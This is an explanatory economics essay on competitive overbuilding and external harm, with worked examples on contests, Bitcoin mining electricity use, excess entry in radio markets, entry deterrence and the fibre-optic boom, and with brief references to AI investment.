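# Competitive overbuilding and its costs to others, from mining waste to AI scaling

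## Overbuilding and external harm: the basic ideas

Competitive overbuilding happens when firms, each trying to win a larger share, together build, extract or produce more than is worthwhile after counting the effects on everyone. Economists have described it in advertising, in industries that attract too many firms, and in fisheries and oil fields where each user depletes the stock for the others. Some have recently applied the same reasoning to the data centres that companies are building for artificial intelligence (AI).

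Sensible, well-informed firms can still overbuild. A firm decides how much to build by comparing what it expects to earn with what it expects to pay. Some of those earnings may be money that a rival would otherwise have made, and the project may harm people who never dealt with the firm, such as the neighbours of a smelter. The firm usually has good commercial reasons to ignore the rival's loss and the harm to others, but ignoring them leads it to build too much.

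### The efficient level

Overbuilding usually means building more than the efficient level, which is the quantity that maximizes total benefits minus total costs, counting the gains and losses of buyers, firms and bystanders. This standard uses what people could know when they decided to build, so a reasonable bet that later failed does not count as overbuilding.

Economists look for the efficient level of an activity by comparing the marginal benefit, which is the value of one more unit, with the marginal cost, which is what that unit costs. Another unit raises the net benefit while the marginal benefit is larger and lowers it once the marginal cost is larger, so the efficient level is where the two are equal.

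An investment's net return can differ for the firm and for society. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou distinguished between an investment's marginal private net product and its marginal social net product. The first is what the last unit invested returns to the investor, and the second is what it returns to everyone. Pigou showed that if resources can move freely between uses, national income is largest when the marginal social net product is the same in every use, but investors pursuing their own interest equalise the private product instead.

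Much of the gap between the two consists of externalities, costs or benefits of an activity that fall on someone else and that the price leaves out. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, lists some that a polluting factory leaves out of its accounts: a worse life for the home owner near the smokestack, higher health care costs, lost tourism. The whole gap, for one more unit, is

private gain − social gain = S + H − U

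where S is the profit the unit takes from rivals, H is the harm it does to people outside the industry, and U is the value it gives to buyers or outsiders without the firm being able to charge for it. Both gains are net of the cost of building. When S + H is larger than U, the firm has a reason to go on past the efficient level.

### Taking from rivals and harming outsiders

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) uses the term "business-stealing effect" for the loss of sales that existing firms suffer when a new one enters. More loosely, the term covers any part of a firm's gain that is only a transfer from its rivals. A sale taken from a rival affects total welfare only if the rival was making a profit on it. Where price equals marginal cost, the rival saves as much in costs as it loses in revenue, and the bias towards too many firms disappears.

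Pigou's own example was advertising that only moves customers from one seller to another. If two rivals advertise equally, their efforts cancel out and the money is wasted. He quoted a complaint from a memorandum to a 1908 railway conference that well-paid officials spent their time "scheming how to secure traffic for their own line" instead of running the railways better. He compared such spending to national armaments, in that each party gets a considerable return from its own.

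His example of harm to outsiders was coal smoke. In 1918 an investigator for Manchester's Air Pollution Advisory Board compared the weekly washing costs of working-class households in Manchester and in Harrogate, a clean town. The Manchester households paid 7½ pence a week more for fuel and washing materials. Across the city, this came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting the extra labour, and no factory included any of it in its accounts.

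Overbuilding and external harm can each occur without the other. A town's only factory can blacken people's washing without taking customers from another business, while the railways' canvassers competed for customers without causing that kind of harm to anyone else.

Ronald Coase raised the possibility in 1960 that the people who bear the harm could pay the firm to stop, and this works in some cases. A landlord might pay a polluter to cut its emissions and recover the money in higher rents. But Helbling explains that such a bargain requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and no uncertainty about who is doing what. A hundred thousand households with laundry dirtied by pollution would struggle to meet any of these conditions.

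### Two firms and a market worth 100

A small example shows both problems. Two firms, A and B, share a market worth 100. Each builds either 1 or 2 units of capacity without knowing the other's choice, and they divide the market in proportion to their capacity. Customers gain nothing from extra capacity, which only affects which firm serves them. If the firms build the same amount, each takes in 50. If A builds 2 and B builds 1, A takes in 66.7 and B takes in 33.3.

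Suppose that a unit costs 20. The first number in each cell is A's profit, the second B's.

| Unit cost 20 | B builds 1 | B builds 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds 1 | 30, 30 | 13.3, 26.7 |
| A builds 2 | 26.7, 13.3 | 10, 10 |

If B builds one unit, A earns 30 by building one and 26.7 by building two. If B builds two, A earns 13.3 by building one and 10 by building two. A therefore earns more by building one, whatever B does. The same is true for B because the firms are alike, so both build one unit and earn 30.

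Now let the unit cost fall to 10.

| Unit cost 10 | B builds 1 | B builds 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds 1 | 40, 40 | 23.3, 46.7 |
| A builds 2 | 46.7, 23.3 | 30, 30 |

A now earns more by building 2 units, whatever B does. It earns 46.7 instead of 40 if B builds 1, and 30 instead of 23.3 if B builds 2. So both firms build 2 and earn 30 each, the same as when capacity cost twice as much. The industry still spends 40 in total, but now on 4 units instead of 2. A second unit always brings its builder 16.7 of revenue, all of it taken from the rival, so building it is profitable whenever a unit costs less than that.

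Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. With a unit cost of 20, the equilibrium is also the best the two firms could do together. But with a unit cost of 10, both firms would prefer the 40 they would get by building 1 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

The name comes from a story that the mathematician Albert Tucker told about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game needs four payoffs in the order T > R > P > S: the temptation of being the only one to defect, the reward for joint restraint, the punishment for joint defection, and the "sucker" payoff for being the only one to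 hold back (this S is not the S for stolen profit above). Here they are 46.7, 40, 30 and 23.3. With a unit cost of 20, the payoffs no longer follow this order, because the temptation (26.7) is lower than the reward (30).

A firm in this position can decide from its own payoffs, without guessing what its rival will do. Repeating the game can change how players behave. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, the players did not defect every time. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, pointed out that restraint can be an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end, because each player can threaten to retaliate. That threat is probably weaker for capacity than for prices, because a firm can reverse a price cut within a week but cannot easily undo building a plant.

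Suppose next that each unit of capacity does 5 of harm to people outside the industry.

| | Units built | Combined profit | Harm to outsiders | Profit minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit cost 20, equilibrium | 2 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Unit cost 10, equilibrium | 4 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Unit cost 10, both build 1 | 2 | 80 | 10 | 70 |

Cheaper capacity makes the outsiders 10 worse off without making the firms any richer. Pigou's obvious remedy of charging the firms for the harm fails in this case. With a charge of 5, each unit costs a firm 15, which is still below 16.7, so both keep building 2. To stop this, the charge would have to exceed 6.7, because a charge that covers only the harm doesn't correct for business stealing. A merger would bring the firms down to one unit each even if they ignored the harm to outsiders.

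All this assumes that customers gain nothing from the extra capacity. The two extra units cost 20 to build and cause 10 of harm, so building them would be right if they were worth more than 30 to customers, for example through faster service.

### When a rival's loss is not a waste

Competition often hurts firms without any loss to society as a whole. Suppose a new steel mill opens and the price of steel falls from 12 to 11. The existing mills, which sell 100 units, lose 100 in revenue, and their customers save 100. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, one that works only through prices. If smoke from the new mill also adds 100 to the town's laundry bills, that is a real externality, since nobody gains what the households lose. In the formula above, the fall in price adds 100 to both S and U and cancels out, while the smoke adds 100 to H.

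Pigou called it a fallacy to count the losses of old producers as a social cost of better methods. If those losses counted, the early railways should have compensated the canals, and towns should have kept out electric light to protect their gasworks. The two firms in the example differ from the steel mills because no customer pays less or gets more when both firms double their capacity. So a rival's complaint about lost business is weak evidence of social harm until we know what buyers gained.

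### Overbuilding, forecasting errors and bubbles

An industry can overbuild without a bubble, because overbuilding concerns how much capacity firms build rather than how investors price them. The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times column, defines a bubble as an asset price above intrinsic value, meaning some rational estimate of future returns. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly defines it as the part of a price left unexplained by a model of the fundamentals, and finds that no single test can settle whether AI is in one. In the example with a unit cost of 10, investors could value each firm at exactly the 30 it earns, so there would be no bubble, but the industry would still have twice the capacity it should.

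VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles around an innovation can also yield real benefits, even when investors lose heavily, as long as the money came from equity rather than debt.

Forecasting errors are a separate problem. The Financial Times column describes two kinds. Investors may overestimate what a technology is worth, or they may judge its worth correctly but pick the wrong companies, as those who bought Yahoo and Lycos in the 1990s did while Google was still in a garage. Better information would correct either mistake, but it wouldn't help the two firms in the example because they already know every number in the table.

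The column's main reason for calling AI a boom and not a bubble is that the technology giants are spending to protect very profitable businesses. Generative AI threatens Alphabet's search engine, for instance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceded that his company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but said, "I actually think the risk is higher on the other side." According to the column, this protection is worth a fortune to these firms even if AI creates little new value. This is a fair argument that the spending is not irrational, but it also describes well how overbuilding starts. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models such a contest and derives AI investment about 50% above the efficient level.

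### When firms build too little

Firms with market power tend to produce too little, so less output is not always better. Suppose buyers will take 100 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs 20 to make. Production is worthwhile up to 80 units, where the price has fallen to 20. A single seller stops at 40 units and charges 60, because selling more would mean a lower price on every unit. If each unit did 5 of harm to outsiders, the efficient level would drop to 75, still far above the monopolist's 40. Those 40 units would be too many only if the harm exceeded 40 per unit.

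Some things worth building never get built because, as Mankiw and Whinston note, a monopolist does not capture all the value it creates. The seller here makes 1,600 before set-up costs, and its buyers gain another 800. If the plant cost 2,000 to set up, nobody would build it, although it would be worth 2,400. For the same reason, a pact among rivals to hold back capacity deserves some suspicion, since it may be just a cartel rather than a way to end a wasteful race.

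Research is the standard example of investment that benefits outsiders. Pigou thought it the most important of his examples because many improvements cannot be patented or kept secret, so the inventor's reward soon passes to the public as lower prices.

AI development involves a good deal of business stealing. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly sales from 2024 to 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to AI models. A leading model version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost over the first year. But by their main estimate, the business stealing is only 0.74 of the benefit that buyers receive without paying for it, so developers invest too little in better models. Under other assumptions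 about margins and buyers' sensitivity to price, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, which still implies underinvestment.

The estimate holds rivals' strategies fixed and covers buyers who can switch easily. It concerns the models, not the data centres that run them, so it does not directly contradict the finding of over-investment in *The AI investment race*. More important here, it omits harm to outsiders, which is H in the formula. S is 0.74 of U, so harm worth more than about a quarter of the buyers' uncharged benefit would mean there is too much investment rather than too little.

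## Contests for a fixed prize, and what cheaper inputs do to them

When a unit of capacity cost 10 instead of 20, the two firms that shared a market worth 100 built twice as much and still spent 40 between them. Something similar happens in many contests, which are competitions where players spend to raise their chance of winning a prize, or their share of it, and lose what they spend whether or not they win.

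The economist Gordon Tullock set out the standard model in 1980, using two people who bid for a political favour. A higher bid improves the bidder's chances but doesn't guarantee success, and the loser gets nothing back. Economists call the prize a rent, and rent dissipation is the share of its value that the contestants together spend trying to win it.

### How much the players spend

Suppose n players compete for a prize worth V. Player i buys xᵢ units of some input at a cost of c each, and X is the total that all of them buy. The player receives the share xᵢ/X of the prize, or wins all of it with that probability, which comes to the same thing for someone who cares only about the average result. The player's profit is

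V·xᵢ/X − c·xᵢ

An extra unit raises the player's share, but by less the more the player already holds, because it also dilutes the player's earlier units. The gain from the last unit is V(X − xᵢ)/X², and the player keeps buying until that gain has fallen to the unit's cost:

V(X − xᵢ)/X² = c

If the players are alike, each buys X/n, so X − xᵢ equals (n − 1)X/n. Substituting this and solving for X gives the total input, and multiplying by c gives the total spending:

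X = (n − 1)V/(nc)

cX = (n − 1)V/n

The unit cost does not appear in the second formula. If the cost halves and everyone buys twice as much, each player spends the same amount for the same share, so nobody has a reason to change.

With a prize of 120 and three players, total spending is 80 at any unit cost. In the last column of the table, each unit is assumed to do 0.25 of harm to outsiders.

| Unit cost | Total input | Total spending | Profit of each player | Harm to outsiders |
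| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 80 | 13.3 | 40 |

When inputs are cheaper, contestants waste the same amount of money but buy more units. If the input does nothing except decide who gets the prize, nearly all of it is overbuilding, since a handful of units would settle the matter as well as 160. The players don't care whether a unit costs 0.5 or 2, but the neighbours are worse off at 0.5 because more units get built.

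It also matters whether an input is costly because it uses up resources or because it is taxed. If a tax of 0.5 raises the unit cost from 0.5 to 1, input falls from 160 to 80. The players still spend 80, but half of that becomes public revenue instead of using up resources. A small charge had no effect on the two firms with the market of 100 because they could build only one unit or two. When players can adjust their input by small amounts, any charge reduces it.

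### More players and unequal costs

Two players together spend half the prize, three spend two thirds and ten spend 90%. Before setup costs, each player's profit is V/n², where V is the prize and n is the number of players. This profit shrinks quickly as n grows but never reaches zero, so the cost of setting up eventually stops newcomers. If the prize is 120 and setting up costs 1.2, there is room for ten players. Together they spend 108 on input and 12 on setting up, which is the entire prize.

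Costs may also fall for some players before others. The table shows what happens when the three players get the cheaper input one at a time.

| Unit costs of the three players | Total input | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 96 | 67.2 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 160 | 80 |

When only one player has the cheaper input, total spending falls because that player supplies more of the input and the others cut back. Once two players have it, the third buys none. When the third player gets it too, the saving disappears, but the total amount of input has permanently doubled.

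### Prizes that grow and budgets that run out

In many industries more effort makes the prize larger, so a cheaper input can raise total spending as well as the quantity bought. Suppose the prize is worth 12 times the square root of total input, so that quadrupling the input doubles the prize. At a unit cost of 1, three players buy 100 units in total and compete for a prize of 120. At a unit cost of 0.5, they buy 400 units and compete for a prize of 240, and their total spending doubles from 100 to 200.

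Some of that input is worthwhile if the larger prize is a real gain to society and not just money taken from someone else. In that case the efficient amounts are 36 and 144 units, and the players buy nearly three times as much at either cost. Economists have also modelled AI investment as a contest, and there too it matters how much effort enlarges the prize.

The effect of cheaper inputs depends on whether players are limited by money or by quantity. In the original contest for 120, suppose that nobody can raise more than 20. All three players hit the limit and spend 60 in total. Halving the unit cost still doubles their input, from 60 to 120. If instead each can get only 20 units, perhaps because chip makers have no more to sell, halving the cost leaves total input at 60 and cuts total spending to 30.

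### Can the players spend more than the prize?

Some contests reward the biggest spender more sharply. Tullock allowed for this by raising each player's input to a power R before calculating their chances of winning. With R = 1, a player who buys twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win, and with R = 3, eight times as likely. By the usual calculation, two players competing for a prize worth V each spend RV/4, so together they spend the prize's full value at R = 2 and 150% of it at R = 3.

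*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that this excess, which Tullock and others had taken seriously, came from a mistake. A player who expects to lose money can do better by spending nothing, so spending 150% of the prize is not an equilibrium. When R is above 2, the players randomise their spending instead.

They prove that expected spending never exceeds the prize. Either player can guarantee a profit of at least zero by staying out, so neither expects a loss in equilibrium. The players' expected profits add up to the prize minus their expected spending. That sum cannot be negative, so expected spending cannot exceed the prize. The result holds for two players and any value of R. It applies to average spending, so two players who both happen to bid high can still together spend more than the prize in a single round.

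Baye and colleagues then returned to an experiment from 1989 in which Millner and Pratt had people compete in pairs for eight dollars.

| Share of the prize spent | R = 1 | R = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Millner and Pratt's prediction | 50% | 150% |
| Corrected prediction | 50% | 97.5–100% |
| Observed | 56% | 84% |

At R = 3 the players seemed to fall far short of the theory, mostly because of an error in the prediction. Millner and Pratt rounded the payments to the nearest 25 cents, which lowers the predicted figure to about 94%, and the observed 84% is not significantly different from that. The test was imperfect because players could add to their bids over a short period, whereas the model has them bid once, simultaneously. Shogren and Baik corrected this in 1991 and found results consistent with the prediction for R = 1.

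Outside the laboratory, contestants often spend much less than the formula implies. Companies, for example, lobby for favours worth far more than they spend on lobbying. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, suggest that each extra dollar matters less to people the more they win, so they spend a smaller share of the prize's value when the prize is large. This would also explain why subjects in experiments, where prizes are small, tend to overspend. In this model too, the share they spend doesn't depend on the unit cost of effort, so they buy more effort when it gets cheaper.

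### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose payments are recorded in a shared ledger that no bank or company runs. Miners, who own specialised computers, compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, by guessing numbers until one of them solves a puzzle. The winner receives new bitcoins and the fees attached to the payments. A miner who makes 1% of the guesses wins about 1% of the blocks, so mining is close to a Tullock contest with R = 1. The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025) put the prize at about $17.2 billion for 2025, of which fees made up about 1%.

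More guessing does not produce more bitcoins, because the software resets the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks to keep blocks arriving every ten minutes on average. The puzzle becomes harder when miners add machines and easier when they switch them off. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) reported that the difficulty fell by 9.13% on 14 November 2026.

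Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018) show in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* that when anyone may join, newcomers enter as long as they expect a profit, so in the long run the miners' combined costs equal the prize. Changing the difficulty of the puzzle does not change this, because it only affects how long each block takes. Halving the ten-minute target would double the resources used, since the prize would come twice as often.

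The model extends earlier models of research races, in which firms spend to finish sooner, but Bitcoin miners cannot shorten the average race for long. Ma and colleagues point out that a single miner with no competitors could run the whole network on a laptop. They did not model what competition might contribute to security, so their result includes the cost of free entry but not that possible benefit.

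### Better chips and cheaper electricity

More efficient mining chips seem like an obvious way to save electricity, but the contest largely cancels the saving. Let e be the electricity needed for one guess and p the price of electricity. If electricity is a miner's only cost, a guess costs pe. With many miners, total spending is close to the whole prize V, so

number of guesses = V/(pe)

electricity used = e × V/(pe) = V/p

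When a chip needs half as much electricity per guess, miners make twice as many guesses, so their electricity use and their bill stay the same. If the price of electricity halves instead, they use twice as much electricity and their bill still stays the same.

Miners also have to pay for their machines. If they spend a share s of the prize V on electricity at price p, they use sV/p units of it. Better chips can therefore reduce electricity use if they are expensive enough to lower s. A period of high profits also lowers s.

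The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 firms that together had nearly half of the network's computing power. They paid a median of $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity, which made up more than 80% of their cash operating costs. Those costs do not include wear on the machines. At that price, the $17.2 billion prize would buy about 380 billion kilowatt-hours (380 TWh) a year. Estimates of actual use are about half that, which seems reasonable because the prize also covers machines, other costs and profits.

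Between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, the electricity needed per guess fell by about 60%. But the network's computing power grew by 455%, so its electricity use more than doubled despite the large gain in efficiency. The formula predicts roughly level electricity use when the prize and the price of electricity are constant. The extra growth must therefore have come from something other than better chips, most likely a more valuable prize, so these figures do not show that better chips cause higher consumption.

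Nobody can meter the whole network's electricity use because its miners are anonymous and spread around the world. Cambridge's regular index therefore assumes that miners run only profitable machines, and it gives a best guess with lower and upper limits, as its *Methodology* explains. That assumption builds in much of the contest model, so the survey of actual equipment is a better check on the theory.

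Bitcoin mining used about 190 TWh of electricity a year as of December 2025, up from 138 in June 2024, according to the latest survey estimate in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). The figure is preliminary and comes from miners with a little more than half of the computing power. They had moved towards cleaner electricity, but estimated emissions rose by a fifth, to 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Computing power was near 1.1 zettahashes (1.1 billion trillion guesses) per second in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). That is close to the 2025 record of about 1, so electricity use has probably not changed dramatically since the survey.

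### Who pays for the electricity

Miners who move into a town can raise the price everyone else pays for electricity. In *When cryptomining comes to town*, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) measured this in Upstate New York, where cold weather and cheap hydropower had attracted miners early. They combined monthly data on each town's electricity use with local wholesale prices.

Electricity prices affect how much people use, but use also affects prices, so the effect of price on use is hard to isolate. Benetton and colleagues got around this by using the price of Bitcoin. When it rises, miners want more electricity, but households have no obvious reason to change their use unless electricity prices change. Any link between the price of Bitcoin and household use should therefore come through the price of electricity. This assumption is plausible, although something else that moved with Bitcoin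 over those years could distort the result. The estimates held up when the researchers adjusted for the weather and looked only at changes from one period to the next.

Households cut their electricity use by only 0.07% when the price rose by 1%, so they mostly paid more. Mining added about $88 a year to the average household's bill and $168 to the average small business's. Across the region, this cost households $204 million and small businesses $92 million, while local governments collected about $40 million in extra taxes.

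An article by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports the researchers' estimate for the whole United States as about $1 billion a year. This number is much rougher than the New York one. It comes from a 2021 draft that put the New York cost at $244 million and the region's share of American mining at a quarter, so it looks like little more than the New York figure multiplied by four. Two of the three researchers had funding from a programme of Ripple, which supports a rival cryptocurrency, though the data on electricity use and prices are public.

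Higher bills harm the people who pay them, but they are mostly a pecuniary externality, like the lower steel price that hurt the existing mills. The extra money goes largely to power producers. Benetton and colleagues estimate that mining raised producers' revenue by up to $415 million, including what the miners themselves paid, and their profit by at least $62 million. So the $296 million measures the cost to local customers rather than the loss to society. The study leaves out pollution from the additional power plants, which is a real loss.

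Mining doesn't always raise electricity bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains that a utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales and may lower its rates, while one that has to build a new plant may raise them. Miners also point out that they can switch off when the grid is short of power. The firms in the Cambridge survey reported cutting 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023, probably around 1% of their annual use, though a cut during a shortage helps a grid more than the same cut at another time.

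In China, where the government fixes electricity prices, the harm would have to come through shortages. Benetton and colleagues found that after miners entered a Chinese city, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% and wages by 10%. These effects are surprisingly large, and Chicago Booth, citing the 2021 draft, reported declines of only 0.36% and 0.68%, so I would not put much weight on either set.

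### What mining bans achieved

A ban on mining in one country doesn't change the prize. The remaining miners earn more per guess, so people elsewhere add machines until the extra profit is gone. In the contest model, a ban lowers the world's electricity use in the long run only if it pushes miners towards more expensive electricity.

China had more than half of the world's Bitcoin mining when it banned mining in May 2021. In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) compared the four main mining provinces with the rest of the country before and after the ban. Monthly electricity use in the mining provinces fell by about 5%, equal to 0.59% of China's total.

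Some of the mining soon moved to the United States. China exported more mining machines to the US, and electricity use rose in the states that already had large mines. Old coal plants supplied most of the additional power. George and colleagues estimate that relocation cancelled 31–37% of the ban's global effect over two years.

That is less than the contest model would suggest, but the estimate may miss some of the mining that moved to other countries. By December 2021, Kazakhstan had 13% of the world's mining and China had 21%, according to figures that the Congressional Research Service cites, so a good deal of mining had also resumed illegally in China.

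Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended the contest in September 2022, when it stopped rewarding guesses and began choosing who adds the next block according to how much currency each participant has put up as a deposit. This cut the network's own electricity use by more than 99%. But many of its miners had general-purpose chips, and some of them switched to smaller currencies that still paid for guesses. George and colleagues estimate that this offset about 30% of the saving. Almost none of the miners switched to Bitcoin, because mining it profitably requires chips made for that purpose.

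### Does the spending buy security?

Bitcoin's defenders argue that the spending is not wasted, because it protects the ledger. Someone with more than half the computing power could rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice (a 51% attack). The more honest miners spend, the more an attacker has to spend to overtake them. Attackers have done this to some smaller cryptocurrencies, but never to Bitcoin.

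Even if the argument is right, it justifies the money miners spend but not the electricity they use. An attacker with the same costs as everyone else must match the honest miners' X guesses at a cost of c each. When c falls, X rises in proportion, so the total, cX, stays the same. At the 2025 level of revenue, an attack would cost at most about $2 million an hour, plus the trouble of finding enough machines. Cheaper electricity therefore adds guesses and pollution without making an attack more expensive. Growth in computing power also overstates the growth in security, because an attacker can buy the better chips too.

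When China banned mining, Bitcoin lost roughly half of its computing power within weeks, and nobody carried out a successful attack. This suggests that miners had been spending somewhat more than the network's security required, although the drop lasted only months and an attacker would have needed time to prepare.

There is also little reason to expect miners to spend the right amount. Nearly all of the prize is new coins, so its value depends on a fixed schedule and the market price of Bitcoin, and nobody adjusts it to the risk of an attack. Ethereum's method provides protection with far less electricity, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it gives more power to those with the largest deposits. People who value Bitcoin because no one is in charge of it may find that unacceptable.

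The number of new coins per block halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024. This will test the defence further, because spending on security will fall too unless fees or the price of Bitcoin make up the difference. Miners are also moving some of their power and sites to AI data centres, which The Block warns could weaken the network.

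## Capacity built to take customers from rivals

Extra guesses in Bitcoin mining produce no extra coins, but in most industries a new competitor raises total output and lowers the price. Much of what it sells would have come from existing firms anyway, though, and it still has to pay for its own factory, network or transmitter. In 1986 Mankiw and Whinston worked out when this leads to too many firms.

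### Why too many firms enter

In their model, identical firms first decide whether to enter a market. Those that enter pay a set-up cost they cannot recover, then compete. The question is how the number of entrants compares with the number a planner would choose if the planner could limit entry but not control the prices firms charge afterwards.

Mankiw and Whinston assume that each new firm raises total output but reduces the sales of the others, which is the business-stealing effect, and that the price stays above marginal cost. The effect of one more firm on total welfare is then

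entrant's profit − (price − marginal cost) × output its rivals give up

The planner stops adding firms when this sum reaches zero. The entrant's profit is still positive at that point, because it offsets the negative second term. More firms therefore enter until no profit is left. The last firms to enter break even but make society poorer.

This example uses the market from the first section, where buyers want 100 − P units at a price of P and each unit costs 20 to make. It assumes that the set-up cost is 100 and that each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given.

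| Firms | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 300 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 156 | 2,048 | 2,672 |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 2,450 | 2,450 |

Three firms would be best for society, but a fourth enters because it can make a profit of 156 after its set-up cost. It sells 16 units, but its three rivals cut back by 4 each, so total sales grow by only 4. Those 4 extra units are worth 72 more than they cost to make, but the fourth firm spends 100 to set up, so society loses 28. Entry continues until there are seven firms.

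In a linear market like this one, if the best number of firms is n, the number that enter is (n + 1)^1.5 − 1, rounded down. Thirteen firms enter where five would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be best.

The losses are much smaller than one might expect from these numbers. When three firms would be best, the loss is 7.8% of the surplus the market could yield without set-up costs. It is 5.2% when five would be best and 3.8% when eight would be. The extra firms also lower the price. With seven firms instead of three, buyers gain 650 and the firms lose 900, so most of the firms' loss is a transfer to their customers.

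Lower set-up costs attract even more firms, but the loss shrinks towards zero as long as crowding pushes the price down to marginal cost. If the firms jointly keep the price high, the loss doesn't shrink, and the result is almost the same as a contest for a fixed prize. Suppose they all charge 60, as a monopolist would. They sell 40 units in total regardless of how many firms there are, so sixteen firms enter and spend the whole 1,600 of profit on setting up.

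### When entry is right, or too low

The excess disappears if firms take the price as given, since price then equals marginal cost. But Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) proved in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* that too few firms enter if a new firm increases its rivals' sales, as a shop might by bringing more people to a street.

A more common objection is that new firms add product variety, which gives buyers a benefit the firms cannot fully charge for. This offsets at least part of the harm from business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston show that either the benefit or the harm can be larger, depending on the shape of demand.

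Firms also differ in their costs, and society gains when a low-cost producer takes sales from a high-cost one. *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms* (Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero, 2012) gives an example in which high-cost entrants push a low-cost incumbent to produce more. Two enter, although about six would be best for society. The example is extreme because the entrants' marginal cost is twelve times the incumbent's, but it shows that business stealing alone doesn't prove there are too many firms.

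### American radio stations

Radio suits the theory well because serving an extra listener costs a station nothing and stations with similar programmes mostly take listeners from each other. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999), Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel studied 135 American metropolitan markets to estimate how listening and advertising revenue change with the number of stations. They inferred stations' costs from the number operating in each market. If a city has ten stations, the tenth must be covering its costs and an eleventh would not.

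According to the published article, free entry left stations and advertisers worse off by 45% of the industry's revenue than they would have been with the best number of stations. The figure in an earlier draft was 40%.

Neither figure includes what programmes are worth to listeners, who pay nothing, so there is no price to measure it by. Advertisers paid about 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's attention. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that free entry would be optimal if extra programming were worth about three times as much to listeners, or roughly 14 cents an hour, which doesn't seem implausible.

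Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015), in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, revisited the question with data from 2001. The old model, which treats all stations in a city as equally different from one another, again implied that there were four times the optimal number of stations. When they allowed for differences in format and quality, the estimate fell to about twice the optimal number, so variety accounts for a good part of the apparent excess. They also valued listening in money in several ways and concluded that there were probably still too many stations.

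### Building early to keep rivals out

A firm may also build more capacity than it needs so that rivals stay out. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that existing firms can hold enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, and that some of it may sit idle. Capacity deters entry better than a promise because the firm cannot easily undo it.

Suppose a single firm serves the market in the table, and that half of the unit cost of 20 pays for the plant and half for running it. If the firm builds 60 units of capacity and threatens to use all of it, a newcomer's most profitable choice is to sell 10 units at a price of 30. That would only just cover its set-up cost, so it has no reason to enter. The incumbent then sells 45 units and leaves 15 units of capacity idle.

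But the threat isn't believable, because if the newcomer entered with 10 units, the incumbent would earn more by selling only 40 units (1,600 before plant costs) than by running at full capacity (1,200). Avinash Dixit took up this problem in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) and a 1980 article. Capacity deters a rival only if the incumbent would want to use it after the rival arrives. An incumbent may still build a larger plant than it otherwise would, because once it has paid for the plant, only running costs matter, and low running costs make it a tougher competitor. But in Dixit's model it doesn't build capacity just to leave it idle.

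Economists disagree about how often firms do this. In the chemical industry, a natural place to look for it, incumbents rarely built spare capacity to deter entry. Idle plants are weak evidence of this strategy, because a firm that overestimated its sales would also have them.

### The fibre-optic boom

After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition, dozens of companies raised money to build networks. Between 1997 and 2001 they laid about 39 million miles of fibre-optic cable, worth $90 billion, according to the Dallas Fed's *Is Telecom Disconnected or Just on Hold?* (2002). In Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, a consultant in Washington says each company was laying fibre next to cable another had laid the month before. The city's mayor eventually halted the digging to keep traffic moving.

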